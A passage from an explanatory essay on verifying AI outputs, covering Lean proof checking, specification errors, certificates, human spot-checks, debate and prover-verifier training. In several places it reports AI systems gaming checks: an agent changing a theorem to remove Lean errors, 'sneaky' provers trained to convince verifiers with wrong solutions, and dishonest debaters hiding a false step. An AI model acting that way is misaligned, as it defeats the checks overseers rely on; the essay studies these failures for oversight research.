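examples is enough to certify x with probability 1 − δ, up to a constant factor, and that in general no smaller number will do. Here d measures how flexible the family of rules is. In one of their examples, the data fill a ball evenly and x lies halfway between the centre and the surface. A linear rule can then be wrong only about the slice of the ball beyond x. With many measurements, that slice is a tiny share of the ball, so the required number of examples grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

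In medicine, the weakest part of the proof is the assumption that a straight line separates successes from failures. If a drug helps one patient and fails another with identical measurements, no rule is right about both. The user can check that the new patient lies inside the triangle, but the certificate contains no evidence for the straight line. Barber and colleagues showed that past data can't support a useful guarantee for each patient without some assumption about how patients vary, and Blum and colleagues make such an assumption to get their guarantee.

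### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. It has its own exact language for definitions, statements and proofs, so a single checker can cover a huge range of claims. AI companies now use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, for many of their mathematical results. For example, OpenAI used Lean to write its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Amit and colleagues also count models that write such proofs as self-proving, with the proof assistant as the verifier.

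Lean's kernel decides whether a proof is valid. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, which are proofs written out in full in Lean's basic logic. In this logic, a proof that A implies B is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If a term applies that function to a proof of something else, the kernel rejects the term. The kernel checks every step this way, down to the definitions and axioms, and confirms that the whole term proves the stated theorem.

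The greatest common divisor is one example. Someone first proves a general theorem in Lean: if g divides both a and b, and g = xa + yb for some whole numbers x and y, then g is the greatest common divisor of a and b. To prove that the answer for 84 and 30 is 6, a model then supplies x = −1 and y = 3, with proofs that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6 and that 6 divides both numbers. The kernel checks that these meet the theorem's conditions. The model could not supply a valid proof for 12, because 12 does not divide 30.

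People almost always build proof terms with tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof or build a bad one, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever it builds. Since the kernel examines only the finished term, it also makes no difference whether a mathematician, a student or a language model produced it, or whether they understood why it works.

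The user still has to check what the proof assumes. An author could declare as an axiom that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 12, and then "prove" it from that axiom. Authors can also leave gaps in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so the user can check that there are none beyond Lean's three standard ones.

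A Lean file can also run code on the user's computer while Lean processes it, and that code could interfere with the check. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. Comparator processes the submitted proof in an isolated environment, then checks the resulting proof term outside that environment and confirms that it proves the user's theorem. It does not check whether the theorem expresses what the user meant.

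Users who don't trust the author still have to trust the kernel, which can have bugs. In a July 2026 release note, Lean (2026) reported fixing a kernel bug that had let a deliberately constructed file prove any statement, even when comparator was used. Independent checkers reduce this risk because a false proof then has to get past several programs with different bugs. The checker in *Lean4Lean* (2026) can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel.

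## What can still be wrong when the proof checks?

A proof or other certificate supports only the claim it states, which is often narrower than "this answer is right". A user who sees the word "verified" beside an output may not notice the difference. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the mathematics of inferring causes from measurements, states that a "machine-checked proof certifies its formal statement and nothing else."

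| Certificate | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of correctness | The output meets a written specification | Whether the specification and the input data are right |
| Proof of execution | A particular program produced this output from this input | Whether the output is right |
| Robustness certificate | Small changes to the input would not change the label | Whether the label is right |
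| Average-performance certificate | The model's accuracy, or a similar average, is close to a claimed value | Whether this output is right |
| Certificate from training data | Every rule in a chosen family that fits the data gives this label | Whether the family contains a right rule |
| Pipeline certificate | The calculations are right if a language model's judgements are | Whether those judgements are right |

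### Proof that a program ran

A hospital that uses a model over the internet can't see what runs on the provider's computers. *NanoZK* (2026) describes two risks. The provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or return an output that the advertised model never computed from the hospital's input. A proof of execution addresses both. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that fixes its numerical weights without revealing them. Each output then comes with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey, write the claim as

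Output = Program(Input).

The right answer doesn't appear in this equation. With such a proof, Bob would know that the model with the 90% score returned 42 and that nobody had tampered with the answer. This is useful because otherwise he couldn't be sure that the score applied to whatever produced his answer. But the model gets one question in ten wrong even when it runs exactly as its developer built it, and those wrong answers would have valid proofs too. Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that public records of a model's data and outputs make the model trustworthy. They note that even proof that a particular model ran doesn't show that the model meets its users' expectations.

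Such proofs are also slow to produce. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that needs 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for Llama-3 8B, a small language model. At that rate, proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. None of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed offered such proofs. Allen and colleagues describe a statistical check that adds only milliseconds. Its strong guarantee covers a provider who swaps in a different model, but not one who fabricates the whole computation.

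### Stable but wrong labels

An attacker can sometimes fool an image classifier by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Robustness certificates are a defence against this. For an image x, a classifier f and a distance r, the certificate guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance r of x.

A program that labels every image "cat" would satisfy this guarantee for any r, so the guarantee can't be evidence that the label is right. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that this problem also matters for real classifiers. They changed images by more than the certified distance, but in ways people would hardly notice. The classifiers mislabelled the altered images and issued certificates for the wrong labels.

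Those certificates were valid, since the classifier would give the same wrong label to images close to the altered one. Ghiasi and colleagues accept this, but warn against reading a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that a certificate cannot show whether someone altered the image before the classifier received it.

### Certified averages

Interactive proofs can also certify a model's accuracy. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study an auditor who has few resources and doesn't trust the model's owner. Suppose the owner claims 90% accuracy, and the auditor wants to know if it is really 85% or lower. In the simplest method, the auditor draws several hundred new inputs, the owner marks the model's output on each as right or wrong, and the auditor rechecks some of the marks at random.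 If the marks overstate the accuracy by 5 points, at least 5% of them are false, so 60 rechecks will find a false one about 95% of the time.

Detecting a gap of g takes about 1/g² inputs but only about 1/g rechecks, which saves a lot of work if each recheck needs an expert. The same approach works for other averages, such as calibration or fairness between groups. The approach is less precise when the two sides disagree about what counts as right. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this case works only if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If the owner's doctors and the auditor's doctors differ on 3% of diagnoses, it can't detect a gap of 5 points.

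An average also depends on whose cases it includes. In Ngo and Kim (2026), *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, a developer publishes a model with a certificate that any user can check against a modest sample of their own data. If the check passes, the model is about as good for that user's population as one the user could have trained with the same method on a much larger sample. A hospital whose patients differ from the developer's could therefore find out whether the model suits its own patients. But the training method may not produce a very accurate model for anyone, and even an accurate model can be wrong about an individual patient.

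### Lean on top of a language model's judgements

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check the calculations around a language model. Suppose a model recommends a drug. A program splits the recommendation into claims, and a language model judges whether the available documents support or contradict each one. Lean then proves a statement about these judgements, such as that the share of claims judged to be contradicted is below a set limit.

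Koomullil gives the example of a recommendation that has 95% support but falsely claims that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range. The drug's official label, which the system had retrieved, contradicts this claim. A score that counts only support would hide the problem, but the certificate also takes contradictions into account. In a test on a public set of questions, the method caught every contradiction Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the answers without one.

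Another test used conditions checked in Lean to stop an AI agent from taking unsafe actions on files. These conditions blocked 67% of the planted unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The unsafe actions that passed the Lean check got through because the written conditions did not cover them, not because any proof was faulty.

Koomullil's guarantees depend on five named assumptions about models and data, including that the splitting into claims and the judgements of support are right. Lean treats these assumptions as axioms, so users can see exactly what they are assuming by running the command that lists a theorem's axioms. This is more than a confidence score offers, but the list is not evidence that the assumptions hold. Koomullil does not try to prove claims such as "this diagnosis is correct", and if the documents contain an error that the model repeats consistently,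 the certificate will not detect it.

### A proved dose that is wrong

Suppose a hospital program calculates children's doses of a drug at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. Someone has proved in Lean that for every weight w, the program returns

dose(w) = the smaller of 15 × w and 1,000.

A model reads each child's weight from a scanned form. One form lists 40 pounds (about 18 kg), but the model reads it as 40 kg. The proof is valid and the arithmetic is right, but the program returns 15 × 40 = 600 mg, more than twice the roughly 270 mg that the rule gives for this child.

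More certificates would not necessarily help. A proof of execution would confirm that the program returned 600 for an input of 40. Allen and colleagues also describe ways to prove that data came from a particular source, but these can't show that the data are true, so a proof that the input came from the hospital's form would not reveal the misread unit.

The hospital could extend the specification to reject weights that are implausible for the child's age. That would catch 40 kg for a five-year-old, but not 18 kg misread as 16. The dosing rule may also be incomplete. If the drug leaves the body through the kidneys and this child's kidneys are weak, even 270 mg may be too much. A nurse can catch a wrong weight by weighing the child again, but only someone who knows the drug can notice that the rule should account for kidney function.

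Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no proof can close this gap between a specification and what people mean. To prove that a formal statement matches an intention, someone would first have to write the intention formally, and it would then be unclear whether that second statement matched. The process has to end in an unproved judgement. They are right about proof, but their further conclusion that a machine can't make that judgement does not follow. Nobody can prove that an English translation of a French contract is faithful, yet translators, and perhaps models, can usually get it right.

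Even a low rate of specification errors matters. The programmer's calculation assumed that the specification was correct, and at a proof rate of 90% she spent an average of 0.9 hours per program. Suppose 2% of the proved programs meet a specification that leaves out something she needs, and she loses the usual 100 hours on each. Her average rises by 1.8 hours to 2.7, almost as much as the 2.86 hours for human review.

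### How often translations go wrong

When a user describes a task in ordinary language, a person or a model must translate it into a formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a calculus example in which the translation swaps the order of "there is" and "for every". The same swap would turn "someone in this room is at least as tall as everyone in it" into "for everyone in this room, someone is at least as tall". The second sentence is trivially true, because each person is as tall as themselves, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning.

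Lean rejects a statement that breaks its rules of grammar and types, but a statement that passes, or "compiles", may still mean the wrong thing. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. Showing the agent Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but translations that the judges rejected made up nearly half of this gain, as the agent could get rid of an error message by changing the theorem.

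Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled on the first attempt 94.3% and 96.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 judged the statements and rejected 54, but newer AI models reviewed those rejections more closely and attributed only four to translation errors. Most of the others were GPT-5.2's mistakes or came from flawed textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the textbooks may have been in the models' training data, so the models' true error rate is unknown.

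As translators improve, a judge's warnings are more often wrong. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are bad, that share falls to 8%.

Research mathematics is harder to state formally, even for experts. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* and reviewed each translation. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues also report that the maintainers of a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had accepted 511 corrections for such mistakes by October 2026.

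A wrong output may be more likely to be mistranslated than a right one. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps, or 2%, and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, or 19%. A common cause was the system silently repairing a small slip. This error is especially harmful when someone wants to know whether an output is right, because Lean may then accept a proof of the repaired version.

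### How people test a translation

A common way to check a formal statement is to have a model translate it back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that the second translation can hide errors in the first. It might, for example, restore a missing condition. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested an automated judge of this kind on competition problems. The judge approved one system's translations for 97.5% of the problems, whereas human experts approved 62.7%. The paper also reports mismatches between the English and formal versions of more than half of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a collection that researchers had long used to compare theorem provers.

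Newer judges may be more reliable, but they still have trouble with hard cases. An automated check in *Sage* (2026) agreed with the majority of three experts on 71.1% of a small, deliberately hard sample. In the Lean library for inverse problems, an AI reviewer accepted a faulty definition.

Attempts to prove a statement can also reveal mistakes in it. If a famous problem has a very short solution, the formal version is probably missing a condition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes regular runs of AI provers on a collection of open problems, partly to find such mistakes. One entry was a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about shapes. *h1* (2026) reports that this version lacked a basic condition and that a contributor supplied a counterexample in Lean. The counterexample was valid but had no bearing on the real conjecture.

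Repeated failure to prove a statement can also be a warning that it may be false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI agent that kept trying to prove three false statements, making increasingly drastic changes to its proofs. The statements had passed several rounds of the AI's own review before a person found counterexamples.

The part that people need to read can be short. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, less than 0.3% of the total. But the statement files contained 218 definitions of their own, many for concepts that Lean's main library already defines. An expert has to compare each definition with the concept's usual meaning.

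One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, led to a public dispute over whether the objects it constructs meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Kallel and El Louadi say the formal statement includes that condition with its standard definition. If so, the kernel has checked that the objects meet it, and readers only need to check the other definitions in a 223-line file.

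### What the user trusts besides the statement

Even if the theorem states the right property, the user depends on the trusted base, which is everything that could let a false theorem pass if it were faulty. It includes the kernel, the axioms, any compiled code whose results the proof uses, and the hardware. A hardware fault could corrupt a check, but repeating the check on another machine would probably expose it.

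In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that had allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Ramana Kumar's disproof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a definition, but exploiting this required bypassing the software that normally passes definitions to the kernel.

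Compiled code caused a different failure. Lean's native_decide feature lets a proof rely on the result of a compiled program instead of having the kernel work through a long calculation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. For a position far beyond the end of a text, the definition gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used that contradiction to derive a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel worked correctly, and a careful user would have noticed the problem because the command that lists axioms showed the extra assumption that the compiled result was correct.

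A proved program also needs other software to run. *log who watches the watchers*, a post from April 2026, examines a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It reports a flaw in a part the specification did not cover, and a memory error in the runtime, the unproved code that compiled Lean programs depend on. Neither made the theorems false, but a user would have been wrong to take "proved correct" to mean "safe to run".

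Lean's developers host a website where anyone can submit an independent checker, and disagreements between checkers expose bugs. Comparing checkers works well against accidental errors but less well against a malicious author, who can look for a different bug in each checker and combine them in one proof, as happened with the Collatz proof. *Lean4Lean* recommends formally verifying the checker, along with testing and independent versions, and that work has already exposed one bug that could have let a false proof pass.

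When a proof isn't written to fool the checker, a wrong statement is a much greater danger than a faulty kernel. The false proofs of Collatz and Fermat took deliberate effort, but the mathematicians who translated the *Annals* theorems made 11 mistakes in 50 while trying to get them right.

### Which tasks have a specification

An arithmetic question usually provides its own specification. A manager can write down the rules for a hospital's staff schedule, such as two nurses on every shift and no one on two shifts in a row, and a program can check a schedule against them almost instantly. But the manager may forget a rule, for instance that one of the two nurses must have intensive-care training.

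Code is harder to specify. If a programmer requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. She also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A complete specification may be impractical for a large program, but she can still prove important properties, for example that the program never reads memory it shouldn't.

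Nobody has a comparable specification for diagnosis, so a program can't check "this patient has pneumonia" against an exact definition that covers every scan and history. The forecast "this patient will be alive in a year" is exact enough, but no one can check it until the year is over, and the doctor has to choose a treatment now.

Many high-stakes outputs combine tasks that have a specification, such as calculating a dose, with tasks that don't, such as making a diagnosis. If the software marks a whole treatment plan "verified" because the dose calculation has a proof, the doctor may accept an unchecked diagnosis.

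## Can a person do the checking where no program can?

When no program can check a whole output, a person may still be able to check parts of it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc work out how many such checks justify accepting a claim. Their model resembles an interactive proof, except that the verifier is a person who makes mistakes.

Their main example is a conference schedule written by a language model. A program could check the schedule, but the example makes the reasoning easy to follow. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts. In each round, the organiser picks something to check, such as whether a speaker has two sessions at the same time. The model points her to the relevant entries, and she compares them with records that the model can't change. She rejects the claim if a check fails or if she runs out of rounds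 before she has enough evidence.

### How many checks are enough?

The answer depends on two numbers. If the claim is false, a correctly executed check still passes with probability at most q, whatever the model replies. The person executes the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every check that she gets wrong passes. A false claim then fails only if she executes the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

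b = 1 − c(1 − q).

Her evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/b. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the evidence has to reach 20.

The rule works because evidence for a false claim can't grow on average. Each check multiplies the evidence by 1/b with probability at most b and otherwise reduces it to zero, so its average never exceeds its starting value of 1. The evidence can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because reaching it more often would push the average above 20 × 5% = 1. This holds even if the model adapts its replies to her earlier questions.

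Suppose the organiser sets δ at 5% and carries out 95% of checks correctly. The schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and in the worst case it breaks only one. If she picks a requirement to check at random, a correct check misses the fault 19 times in 20, so b = 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.9525. She needs 62 passed checks, because 62 is the smallest n for which 0.9525ⁿ is below 5%.

She would do better to check each of the 20 requirements once. She would then be sure to check the broken one, and would overlook the fault at most 5% of the time. Random checks take longer because they repeat some requirements and leave out others, so after 20 of them there is still a 36% chance that she hasn't checked the broken one.

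Random checks work much better if a single error affects many of the possible checks. Rusins Freivalds published a test of this kind in 1977 for the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a model claims that A times B is C. The user picks a random list t of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times t. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51],

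where a semicolon starts a new row. The last number in C is wrong, because it should be 50. There are four possible lists.

| t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Does the error show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test catches any wrong product at least half the time, however large the matrices are. With q at 0.5 and c still at 0.95, b is 0.525, and five passed tests are enough. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B directly takes about 67 times as much arithmetic as five tests.

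Few everyday claims have such a test. Nobody knows q, the chance of exposing an error, for a question about a diagnosis. Asking the model whether it is sure adds no evidence, because the model can always output "yes" after a wrong answer. In the scheme of Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, the organiser may ask for clarification or follow up a suspicious entry, but she can count only checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

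### The price in rejected true claims

A true claim also has to pass every round. If an honest model replies adequately and the person checks the reply correctly in 94% of rounds, the chance that five rounds in a row go well is about 73%, so she may reject more than a quarter of true claims. The chance that all 62 rounds of the schedule go well is about 2%. These are worst-case figures, because some mistakes would not lead to a rejection.

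More checks make her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one, and sometimes no number of checks keeps both errors rare enough. If she also wanted to accept at least 90% of true claims, those claims would have to pass each of the five rounds about 98% of the time.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare two ways for a person to check a claimed product of two matrices with 20 rows and columns, using the same total effort. They estimate that multiplying the matrices directly could let through 6.2% of false claims, above the 5% target. Five of Freivalds' tests would let through at most 3.3% and accept at least 91% of true claims. These estimates depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each method is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet the targets for both false and true claims.

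In the simulations, a second language model took the place of the person and ran none of the prescribed checks. On a set of hard science questions, one reviewer model accepted 15% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones without asking for a change. On a still harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. Asking more questions does not make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge.

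A trial with people could estimate c, but an average from ordinary use would not be enough for the guarantee, because the value has to hold even if the model gives accurate replies in a form that makes mistakes more likely.

### Training models to write readable solutions

Developers can make checks more reliable by training models to write solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for right answers to school maths problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

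The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model wrote solutions and was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions, and repeated the process.

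The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge, although only the small model, and none of the contractors, had taken part in the training. By the end, the contractors could judge these solutions as reliably as those of the original model, which was much less accurate. But the trained model still solved fewer problems than the one rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

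Giving up some accuracy for readability can save time overall. If the programmer's model is 95% accurate and her review takes two hours and misses 10% of errors, she spends an average of 2.86 hours per program. Suppose a more readable model is only 92% accurate, but a review takes one hour and misses 3% of errors. With a missed error adding 100 hours and a caught one adding 8, her average falls to 1 + 0.08 × (0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 8) = 1.86 hours.

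This learned verifier, like Hammond and Adam-Day's, has no guarantee of soundness. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. So a solution that is easy to read may still contain an error that readers miss. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school maths but much scarcer in medicine or law.

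### Judging one step at a time

Dividing an argument among several people can also make it easier to check. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged only one step, without seeing the review or the other steps. People who judged a claim with no supporting argument could not tell true claims from false ones. Participants who judged steps exposed some of the false claims by finding a step implausible.

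According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, however, people's judgements of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Small errors also add up when an argument has many steps. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, a sound ten-step argument is accepted only 60% of the time.

A model can instead point out the parts of an output that a person should check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but even they sometimes seemed to contain relevant knowledge that their criticisms left out. A user therefore can't treat a lack of criticism as evidence that an output is right.

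Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that OpenAI's CriticGPT was a better critic than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Two advisers who disagree

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the person doesn't have to look for them at random. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model defends the code, and the other objects that a certain function returns a wrong value. They narrow the dispute until it depends on which version of a library is installed. The person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

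Experiments usually compare a debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters, many of them from a university debating team. Judges chose between two answers to questions about stories they had not read. Debaters could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser. The debates were also about a third shorter.

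Michael and colleagues found no difference between a debate and a single adviser when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Better models may have changed this. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% without one, according to a survey, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The debaters could see a text that the judges could not, so some of the gain may have come from learning what the text contained.

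When the debaters have no such advantage, the benefit is less certain. Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran debates in 2024 with language models as judges. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the judges made better decisions after a debate than with a single adviser, but only slightly better ones than they made alone.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Half of the participants held sceptical views about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the adviser argued against it.

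An adviser that is wrong half the time is much worse than most models people would choose to use. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that people were right 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing a wrong one. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would help people more than the debate did. With a 90% accurate adviser, people would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted everything it said. Debate therefore makes most sense when nobody knows how far to trust the model. Its inventors proposed it mainly for such cases, to train and supervise models whose answers people can't judge alone.

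People also did better with debate in the newest trial, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the final nine-point gap could be due to chance.

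Combining several people's answers looked more promising. Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers after a debate, weighting each vote by confidence, and the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also somewhat informative. People who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

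A dishonest debater can also make an error impossible to find. Suppose it splits its argument into 100 claims, and one is false but neither debater can tell which. The opponent knows that something is wrong but can't show the judge where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this has happened in experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to let the opponent give each claim a probability instead of looking for the false one. The first debater then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 claims to be true, and the opponent gives each one 99%. The first debater can't show that any particular claim deserves more, so the conclusion remains in doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under this procedure an honest opponent can defeat a false argument, on average, without much more computing power than the dishonest debater uses. But the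 procedure also rejects true arguments that would collapse if the probabilities were slightly different. Many long mathematical proofs are like this, because one false step breaks them. The theorem assumes idealised debaters and judges, and no experiment has yet tested the procedure with people.

### Evidence without the model's verdict

Many people already work for AI companies checking whether sentences written by a model are true. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this job using 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini. They built an AI system that searched the web and rated each sentence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone and 80.6% for several people voting.

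The system also gave a confidence score. On the 280 sentences where this score was lowest, the system was right 60.5% of the time and the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's vote for these 280 sentences and the system's rating for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This method is similar to the two-threshold policy for checking outputs.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Only one clearly improved their average accuracy. It showed the system's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the system's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

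Adding the system's reasoning and verdict to the display raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but lowered it below the unaided level when the verdict was wrong. Showing two opposing sets of reasoning, as in a short debate, made no clear difference in either case. People may have ignored both sets.

With the evidence, the combined method reached 91.3%, making about 69 fewer errors in 1,918 sentences than the system alone. People took about four minutes per rating, so if five people rated each of the 280 doubtful sentences, avoiding one error would take about 80 minutes of work. That would be a good use of time for medical advice but probably not for film trivia.

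In a later round, the evidence no longer improved people's ratings of the doubtful sentences, and the display that added reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score made those ratings worse. These raters came from the same pool but had had more practice, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Some of the weaker raters may also have left the pool, but either way, Jain and colleagues conclude that the help has to change as reviewers improve. An employer who tested such an assistant only on new staff could keep using it after it had begun to cause errors.

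## Do people rely on an output differently when a proof comes with it?

Very few experiments have directly tested whether a proof changes how people rely on an output. Searches for studies that varied whether users saw a formal proof, a "verified" badge or a failed check turn up one experiment on formal verification, several on labels that certify a whole system, and some small studies of programmers and students. None attached valid proofs to only some outputs and recorded which outputs people accepted.

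### Telling people that a system has a proof

The closest experiment is about investing. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group had a human adviser. The others had a program called FinBot, and the researchers varied what they read about it.

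| Information about FinBot | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its quality | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| An outside body had certified it | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| A mathematical proof showed that it worked correctly | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and investment could all be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect in the medians, but many people chose round sums, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular sum to another. The experiment still doesn't rule out a modest effect. The sums varied so widely that a proof's effect on the average investment could be anywhere from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000.

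It isn't clear that the proof should have made people invest more. In the researchers' example, such a proof could show that the program recommends low-risk investments to every cautious client, but not how much those investments will earn. Participants also never saw a proof, only the bank's claim that one existed, and the money was imaginary.

People who read about the proof felt they understood FinBot better (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for those who read nothing about its quality). But learning the adviser's results had a much larger effect. At the end, half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year, and half that it had lost 3% a year. The first group rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and the second at 3.42, although both had read that market conditions were partly responsible.

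### Labels that certify a whole system

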